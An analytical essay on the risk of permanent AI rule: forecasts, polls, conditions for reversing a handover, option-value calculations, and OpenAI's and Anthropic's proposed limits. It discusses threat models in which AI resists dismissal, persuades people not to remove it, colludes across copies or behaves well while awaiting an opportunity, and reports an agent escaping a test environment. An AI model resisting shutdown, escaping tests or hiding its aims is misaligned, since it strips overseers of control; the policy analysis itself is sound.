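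Some experts have become more worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Researchers' views on policy may have shifted too. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, about 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differed, so the change in opinion may be smaller than the difference between these figures.

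### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and exchanged arguments over several months. They could win prizes for persuading others.

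After months of argument, which hardly narrowed the gap between them, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Superforecasters tended to start from how rarely such disasters happen, while experts tended to start from how AI differs from anything in the past. People disagree about AI rule in the same way, with some applying the failure rates of human regimes to it and others thinking AI would remove the causes of failure.

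A smaller follow-up recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them study each other's reasons for eight weeks. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 stayed far apart, with medians of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon AI would become dangerous rather than whether it ever would.

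The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, so permanent AI rule over eight billion people would not count. The gap between superforecasters' and experts' extinction forecasts therefore does not show how much the two groups disagree about permanent AI rule. They might be closer together on that question, or further apart.

### Who predicted AI progress best

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

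The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

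Some other forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

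These results weaken one reason for dismissing the danger of AI rule, the belief that for many decades AI will remain too weak to govern. They are much less informative about whether AI rule would be permanent. Forecasters can predict test scores by extrapolating from many earlier scores, but they have no comparable record of AI governments. Faster progress could make permanent rule more likely by giving an AI ruler better means of keeping power, or less likely by giving people better tools for checking AI systems before they trust them.

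People can also misjudge how a technology will advance but still predict its social effects correctly. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term records were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

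### What the public wants

In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would support having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. About 51% of European respondents were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were opposed.

The survey was conducted before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI, and some respondents may simply have been expressing a low opinion of politicians. The question also concerned only a share of the seats. An AI with a fifth of the votes in a parliament could not pass a law without human support, and a later parliament could take its seats away. Supporting that arrangement is very different from supporting an AI that nobody could remove.

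Americans' answers about control vary with the wording. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems" and 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% must have agreed with both. Both statements could be true, since people could use AI they control to destroy themselves. But respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which would inflate both figures.

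The same tendency may have affected *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight framings the pollsters tried. A usable off switch would prevent AI rule from becoming irrevocable, so the 86% figure is indirect evidence that Americans would reject irrevocable rule. However, the pollsters did not ask people to choose between an off switch and something else they valued, such as better medical care or protection from a hostile country's AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

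Williams describes a handover as extremely unpopular with the public but mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement has much influence in AI safety. The usual figure for AI safety researchers and advocates as a whole is Teslo's estimate that 30–40% support a handover. This is an informal impression from conversations with people she met in San Francisco, where she had lived for only three weeks when she wrote her essay. They were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 50 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

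It is also unclear what kind of AI rule these supporters favor. The AI company employee in Teslo's essay who reluctantly accepted a handover could count as a supporter or an opponent. So could someone who wanted an AI to have the final say on preventing war but on nothing else. A proper survey would describe a specific arrangement, say whether people could end it, and ask separately whether respondents wanted it, expected it or would tolerate it.

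### Why a forecast of permanent loss can't be scored

If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, this will barely show whether superforecasters or AI experts judged the risk better. Superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62% and AI experts gave it 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

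People could disprove a forecast of permanent AI rule by regaining power, but they could never confirm it, however long they waited.

Estimates differ in what they count as the bad outcome, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes of figures for "doom". Yet it calls the 14.4% mean from the AI Impacts survey an extinction risk, although the survey question also included permanent disempowerment. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares two figures as if both were about extinction. The first, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. The second, Ord's estimate of one in six, covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a lasting dystopia.

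*Existential risk from AI survey results*, an informal 2021 survey, came closer to asking about lost potential. It asked 44 people working on long-term risks from AI how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. One commenter pointed out that questions about falling short of the best possible future invite high answers, since people are unlikely to arrange everything perfectly.

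| Source | Bad outcome | Would comfortable, permanent AI rule count? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | No |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | No |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Only if the respondent thought it severe enough |
| *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI did not do what was intended | Not if people had intended AI to rule |
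| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | AI beyond human control, with no way to regain it | Yes, but so might a rogue AI that did not govern |

Three researchers could all answer 5% to the AI Impacts question while expecting different futures. The first might see a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of permanent AI rule. The second might put extinction at 0.1% and harsh, permanent AI rule at 4.9%. The third might agree with the first about extinction but also see a 40% chance of permanent rule by a kindly AI, which she doesn't regard as severe disempowerment. Survey designers could tell these views apart by asking for the probabilities of extinction, irreversible AI rule, reversible AI rule and continued human rule, which should add up to 100%, and then asking how good each future would be.

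Long-term forecasts could not be scored even if the questions were better worded, but forecasters can also predict nearer events. In May and June 2026 the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chances that one of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism and that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. For many questions, forecasters also had to predict what would happen if AI progressed at a particular speed. Over the next few years their records will show who understands how governments respond to AI, though not who is right about the following thousand years. That understanding is more relevant to the question of AI rule than skill at predicting test scores.

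## Whether a transfer of power to AI could be reversed

To take power back from AI, people would have to know that something was wrong and be able to govern without the AI. Someone would also need the legal authority to end the arrangement, and whoever held power, whether the AI systems or the people who operated them, would have to comply.

A transfer of power can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

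| Situation | Legal authority | Practical capacity | Knowledge | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament can dismiss the AI that runs the tax system, but the last human tax officials have retired | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that allocates housing unfairly disadvantages some families, and nobody audits it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two countries let AI systems enforce a treaty for ever, then regret it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
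| An automated army ignores a lawful order to stand down | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |

The conditions also have to hold at the same time. Suppose a country discovers after 20 years that its AI government has been neglecting the poor, but the last people able to run the ministries retired five years earlier. The country would have lost the ability to govern itself before it saw a reason to take back power.

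Failing one condition can weaken the others. A parliament that can't run the country without AI may still have the right to dismiss it, but the threat isn't credible because everyone knows that dismissal would stop pensions and close hospitals. The AI might also influence what people know. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that people might never undo the harm from a very persuasive AI, even if they could in theory, because it would persuade them not to. The eight-week experiment on American voters suggests that today's chatbots have little power to persuade people covertly, but his argument concerns much more persuasive systems. The obstacle can also be more ordinary. Victims of the Australian and Dutch benefit systems needed years to show that the errors were widespread.

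### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Apollo Research uses "handoff" to mean giving AI significant decision-making power. Some writers on AI safety distinguish between handing over decisions and handing over trust. People hand over decisions when AI systems make the choices, even if a person still signs off on them. They hand over trust when AI systems could ruin or overpower them, so that their safety depends on the systems choosing not to. A programmer who lets an AI write most of her code, and couldn't spot a security hole planted in it, has handed over a little trust. If she also accepts whatever the AI proposes for how the program is organised, she has handed over decisions too.

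A society could hand over trust to AI without handing over decisions, or hand over decisions without much trust. Managers at an AI company might make every important choice while its AI systems design their own successors and guard the company's networks, which would allow the systems to seize the company if they tried. A government might instead follow every recommendation of an AI that runs on a single computer in a guarded room, where a clerk could unplug it. Handing over trust puts compliance at risk, while handing over decisions mainly erodes knowledge and practical capacity.

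Critics find the idea of handing over trust vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says that its shareholders have given up control. These critics would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether power is spread among competing AI systems or concentrated in one. Shareholders usually needn't worry about employees destroying the company, because employees want different things and would struggle to plot in secret. Thousands of copies of one AI, however, might all want the same thing and hardly need to communicate to act on it. A transfer to several independently built systems that monitor one another should therefore be easier to reverse than a transfer to copies of one system, as long as the independent systems don't collude.

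Some forecasters expect powerful organisations to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. The systems would then control their own data centres and improve themselves, while people slowed useful work by insisting on approving each order. These approvals would look like human control but wouldn't help anyone remove systems that resisted.

### Why people might be unable to take power back

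Many accounts of life after a handover give people an advisory role, in which they explain human values to the AI and review and approve its proposals. But reviewing a solution doesn't exercise the same abilities as finding one, choosing it under pressure and carrying it out. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. An organisation that wants to save money will give AI the most expensive decisions early on, and people often learned their judgement by making those decisions. Their reviews might sound competent long after they had lost the ability to do the job.

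People's loss of governing skill would be worse if the AI governed well. No crisis would expose the loss, and paying people to duplicate the AI's work would look wasteful.

The fall in Polish doctors' detection rates is consistent with this worry, but lost skills can return. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and began again in 2015 because it feared attacks on satellite navigation. The Academy still had textbooks and people who knew the method, and nobody was trying to stop it from resuming the lessons.

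Rebuilding an administration would be harder, though not necessarily impossible. Suppose 1,000 people can run a tax system without AI, 5% of those remaining leave each year, and nobody replaces them. About half are left after 14 years and 100 after 45. If those 100 and everyone they trained could each train one more person a year, there would be more than 1,000 again within four years. Lost skill may therefore delay a recovery without preventing it, as long as some people can still teach. But a country in conflict with its AI might have only days to recover.

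Growing dependence could be harder to overcome, because it would affect whether people should take power back. Suppose that, at any point, leaving a bad AI government in place would do 100 units of further harm. In the first year, removing it would do 5 units of harm through disruption, and this harm doubles every five years as farms, banks and hospitals are rebuilt around the system. After about 22 years, removing the AI would do more harm than leaving it in place. People might then be right to leave it in power, even if they had the authority, capacity and knowledge to remove it and it would comply.

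If the government no longer needed human workers or police, people might also lose the leverage to demand a return to human rule. Even a large majority could then have no way to get it.

This case mostly describes what would happen if people did nothing to preserve their ability to take power back. It doesn't show that a society that trained officials and limited its dependence on AI would lose that ability. A ruling AI's values might also drift, or it might fall as human regimes have, but neither would return power to people unless they were ready to use it.

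### Making a transfer reversible by design

People could give an AI a mandate that expires unless they renew it. Roman dictators traditionally held office for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they generally left on time. Then Sulla, who had won a civil war, took the office with no time limit, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. The limit had worked while dictators depended on other Romans who expected them to leave. An expiry date would give people the legal authority to end AI rule, but it would do little to meet the other conditions for reversal.

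Staged delegation would help more. A government could begin with services where mistakes are small and easy to see, and give AI another task only after staff had shown that they could take back the previous one. This should reveal incompetence and bad design, but not a system that behaved well at every stage because it was waiting for a more valuable opportunity.

Human institutions would also need to keep working, not just continue to exist in law. Officials could handle a randomly chosen tenth of cases from start to finish without AI. This would maintain their skills, and comparing their results with the AI's could expose errors. But it would be expensive. If a case costs five times as much when people handle it, the practice would raise the total cost by 40%, and governments under pressure from voters or rivals might abandon it.

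Optimists hope that the AI would return power voluntarily. People might put aligned systems in charge during an emergency, such as an arms race that threatened to become a war. The systems might be just as alarmed as people by the speed of events, slow them down, and negotiate agreements that human leaders couldn't. They would pursue modest aims and leave questions such as how to settle space until people had thought about them longer. Then they would hand back control. On this view, people should keep their institutions intact during the emergency because they may need them again.

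Developers train today's AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and neither people nor the systems can fully interpret what training produces. This weakens the hope that rivals could trust AI negotiators by inspecting their code.

Good intentions might not be enough to make an AI give up power. An AI that cared about people's welfare would have a reason to keep power if it expected them to govern badly without it. For the transfer to be reversible, the AI would have to accept dismissal even when it thought dismissal was a mistake. Its designers would also have to decide who could dismiss it, because an AI that returned power to whoever had appointed it might give control of a country to a few company directors.

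### Whether a stable alternative exists

Mowshowitz's objection that the alternatives to a handover are worse or unstable applies to these designs too. One of his examples is Barak's proposal for AI monitors, which he thinks would require a cap on the speed of AI progress. He notes that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Paying officials to do work that AI could do more cheaply would also be unstable, because it puts whoever pays them at a disadvantage.

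He challenges others to produce a better plan but doesn't prove that none exists. Stability is also a matter of degree. An arrangement that collapsed after 15 years might still be very valuable if people used those years to learn how to check AI systems' goals.

The most detailed attempt to provide such an arrangement is *AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*. It recommends, but does not predict, "Plan A", under which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. The two countries delay it until 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. They also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", which works like nuclear deterrence but threatens the computers on which AI depends. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their announcement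 of the scenario that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The plan addresses several of the conditions for taking power back. Public research would let outsiders see what companies were building, and slower progress would give institutions time to respond. If a country broke the agreement, the others could threaten its computers. But publishing everything would give many more organisations the means to build dangerous systems, and the parties to the agreement would have to watch all of those organisations.

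People could also fail to act on monitoring that works. The plan's examples of failure include regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, officials who underestimate the risks of systems they want to approve, and a leader who decides to race ahead and dares other countries to respond. Better monitoring tools wouldn't prevent these failures of judgement and nerve.

Plan A also does not avoid a handover for good. Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover so far, and its epilogue relies largely on AI to solve humanity's remaining problems. Plan A would make the transfer later and better informed, and it might let people cancel the transfer if they learned that it was too dangerous. That answers only part of Mowshowitz's challenge. The plan also needs far more cooperation than exists, since the American and Chinese governments have so far taken steps towards a hotline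 for reporting AI incidents.

### When refusal closes off the future

People who refuse a handover may also lose options for good. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also calls building it too fast reckless. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and nobody can reverse that kind of loss.

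Amodei's argument is about building AI, though, and people can use AI to cure diseases without letting it govern. His argument supports handing power to AI only if people can't get the benefits, or protect themselves from rivals, while keeping power. He also runs a company that profits from building AI, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to reject it.

Human rule could also cause irreversible harm. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation, and a dictator with loyal AI systems might never lose power. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies succeed in aligning superintelligence, a tiny group of people could end up controlling the only such systems in the world. Refusing to let AI rule would not by itself stop that group, but an AI that enforced a constitution against everyone, including its owners, might stop them.

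Refusing a handover is easier to undo than making one. A country that refuses this year can accept next year, with its officials, laws and army still in human hands. The refusal becomes irreversible only if something else happens in the meantime, such as a disaster that closes off good futures. If human rule carries a 0.5% chance of such a disaster each year, a 20-year delay carries a risk of about 9.5%. But only the part of this risk that AI rule would have removed counts against waiting. If an AI government would have prevented half of these disasters and caused none of its own, the delay adds about 5 percentage points of risk.

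### What the power to reverse is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why people should be especially cautious about choices they can't undo. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. If people might later learn that it is worth more untouched, developing it now loses the chance to use that knowledge. Waiting can therefore be right even when developing now has the higher expected value on present evidence, and even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry called this the irreversibility effect, and it is why waiting has option value.

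Suppose a handover to AI has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −100, compared with 0 for continued human rule. If nobody can reverse it, its expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

It would be slightly better to refuse. Now suppose that waiting costs 2 and reveals which case holds. People would hand over power only in the good case, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

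If they could instead hand over power at once and undo it with a loss of 5 in the bad case, the handover would be worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5.

Being able to undo the handover raises its value by 9.5 units. In this example, a reversible handover is also better than waiting, because people learn whether the AI is good without losing 2 units to delay.

These results assume that waiting reveals whether the AI is good or bad. If it revealed nothing, people would lose 2 and face the same choice as before. Suppose instead that they use the delay to test the AI, that a good AI always passes, and that the tests catch a share *s* of bad ones. If people then hand power only to an AI that passes, waiting is worth 10*s* − 3. That is 2 if the tests catch half of bad AIs, but if they catch fewer than 30%, refusing from the start is better.

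Trying AI rule might not reveal whether the AI is bad either, and people who discovered that it was might be unable to remove it. Let *r* be the chance that they detect a bad AI and remove it in time to lose only 5. The handover is then worth 9.5*r* − 1, which beats a wait that reveals everything only if *r* is above about 84%. Taking power back requires all four conditions, so even a small doubt about each one matters. In the table, each condition has the same chance of holding, given that the others do.

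| Chance that each condition holds | Chance of taking power back from a bad AI | Value of the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8.5 |
| 96% | 85% | 7.1 |
| 90% | 66% | 5.2 |
| 80% | 41% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 6% | −0.4 |

The relevant chance, *r*, is the chance of removing a bad AI government, and mostly the chance of removing the most harmful ones. Officials will usually notice and replace a system that makes clumsy mistakes, but a system that hides its aims and resists removal is much more likely to cause the loss of 100. A long record of withdrawing faulty software would therefore provide little evidence about *r*.

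People might also remove a good AI by mistake. If this happened in a tenth of good cases, and lowered the value of each from 10 to −5, it would reduce the value of the handover by about 1.4.

Rivals weaken the case for waiting less than people often suppose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another country hands the world to its own AI during the delay. If that AI is as likely to be good as one's own, the value of waiting, with perfect learning, falls only from 7 to 6. If it is certain to be disastrous, the value falls to −3.9, and it would be better to hand over power at once, provided that doing so stopped the rival. The case for hurrying therefore requires evidence both that the rival is close and that its AI would be much worse.

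### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals meant to keep people in control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues that AI should increase people's power and that superintelligence's capabilities relative to people should therefore be limited. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and OpenAI would tie the first threshold to people's ability to monitor the models.

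The proposal deals best with knowledge and compliance. People who can follow what a system is doing are more likely to notice when something is wrong, and a system that isn't far beyond them is easier to remove by force if it refuses to give up power, whatever its goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the warning that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

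OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words or word fragments. A lower score usually means a more capable model, but it doesn't measure how well the model can persuade voters, command an army or hide its intentions. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in these abilities if one had better tools or more training after it learned to predict text.

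The proposal is weakest on legal authority. As Constantin notes, the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, and that this put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. The pause is evidence that the company will sometimes stop, but it also illustrates why voluntary limits are unstable, since a company that loses ground by stopping alone has a reason not to do so again.

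Limiting AI's capability would also do little to preserve people's practical capacity to govern without it. AI well below superintelligence could replace most of a civil service, and people would then depend on it even though they could understand it and switch it off.

### Amodei's proposed law and waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies more on the law. He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems generally. He still considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers would withhold it, or be legally required to, if they saw signs of trouble.

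Legal power to block a model would strengthen the condition that OpenAI's proposal neglects. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) approvingly quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for careless harm. Both would help, but lawsuits compensate people only after they are harmed. This could work for victims of a faulty medical system, but not for a society whose courts no longer had any power.

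Blocking a model's release wouldn't stop a company from using it internally, so the limit on self-improvement matters as much as the power to block. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this limit. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow. If each new model would otherwise take 100 days to build, and the company did no work on the next one during the wait, 14 days would slow the cycle by about 12%. The wait is more useful for testing than for slowing development. By the reasoning about option value, it is worthwhile only if evaluators can learn something important in two weeks and the company has to act on what they find.

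Inside evaluators would improve knowledge of AI systems, since they could see ones that the public can't. They would do less to ensure compliance. A company might obey an order to withdraw a model, but a model already running armies or power stations might resist. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but considers the safety standard that Anthropic offers as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate". He also argues that the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself.

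Both companies' plans apply mainly before a transfer of power. They would give people more time and better information to decide whether to transfer power, but neither explains how a country that had already let AI run its ministries could govern without it. A government would have to prepare for that itself, by training officials, giving them real cases to decide and keeping enough of its police and soldiers able to act without AI.
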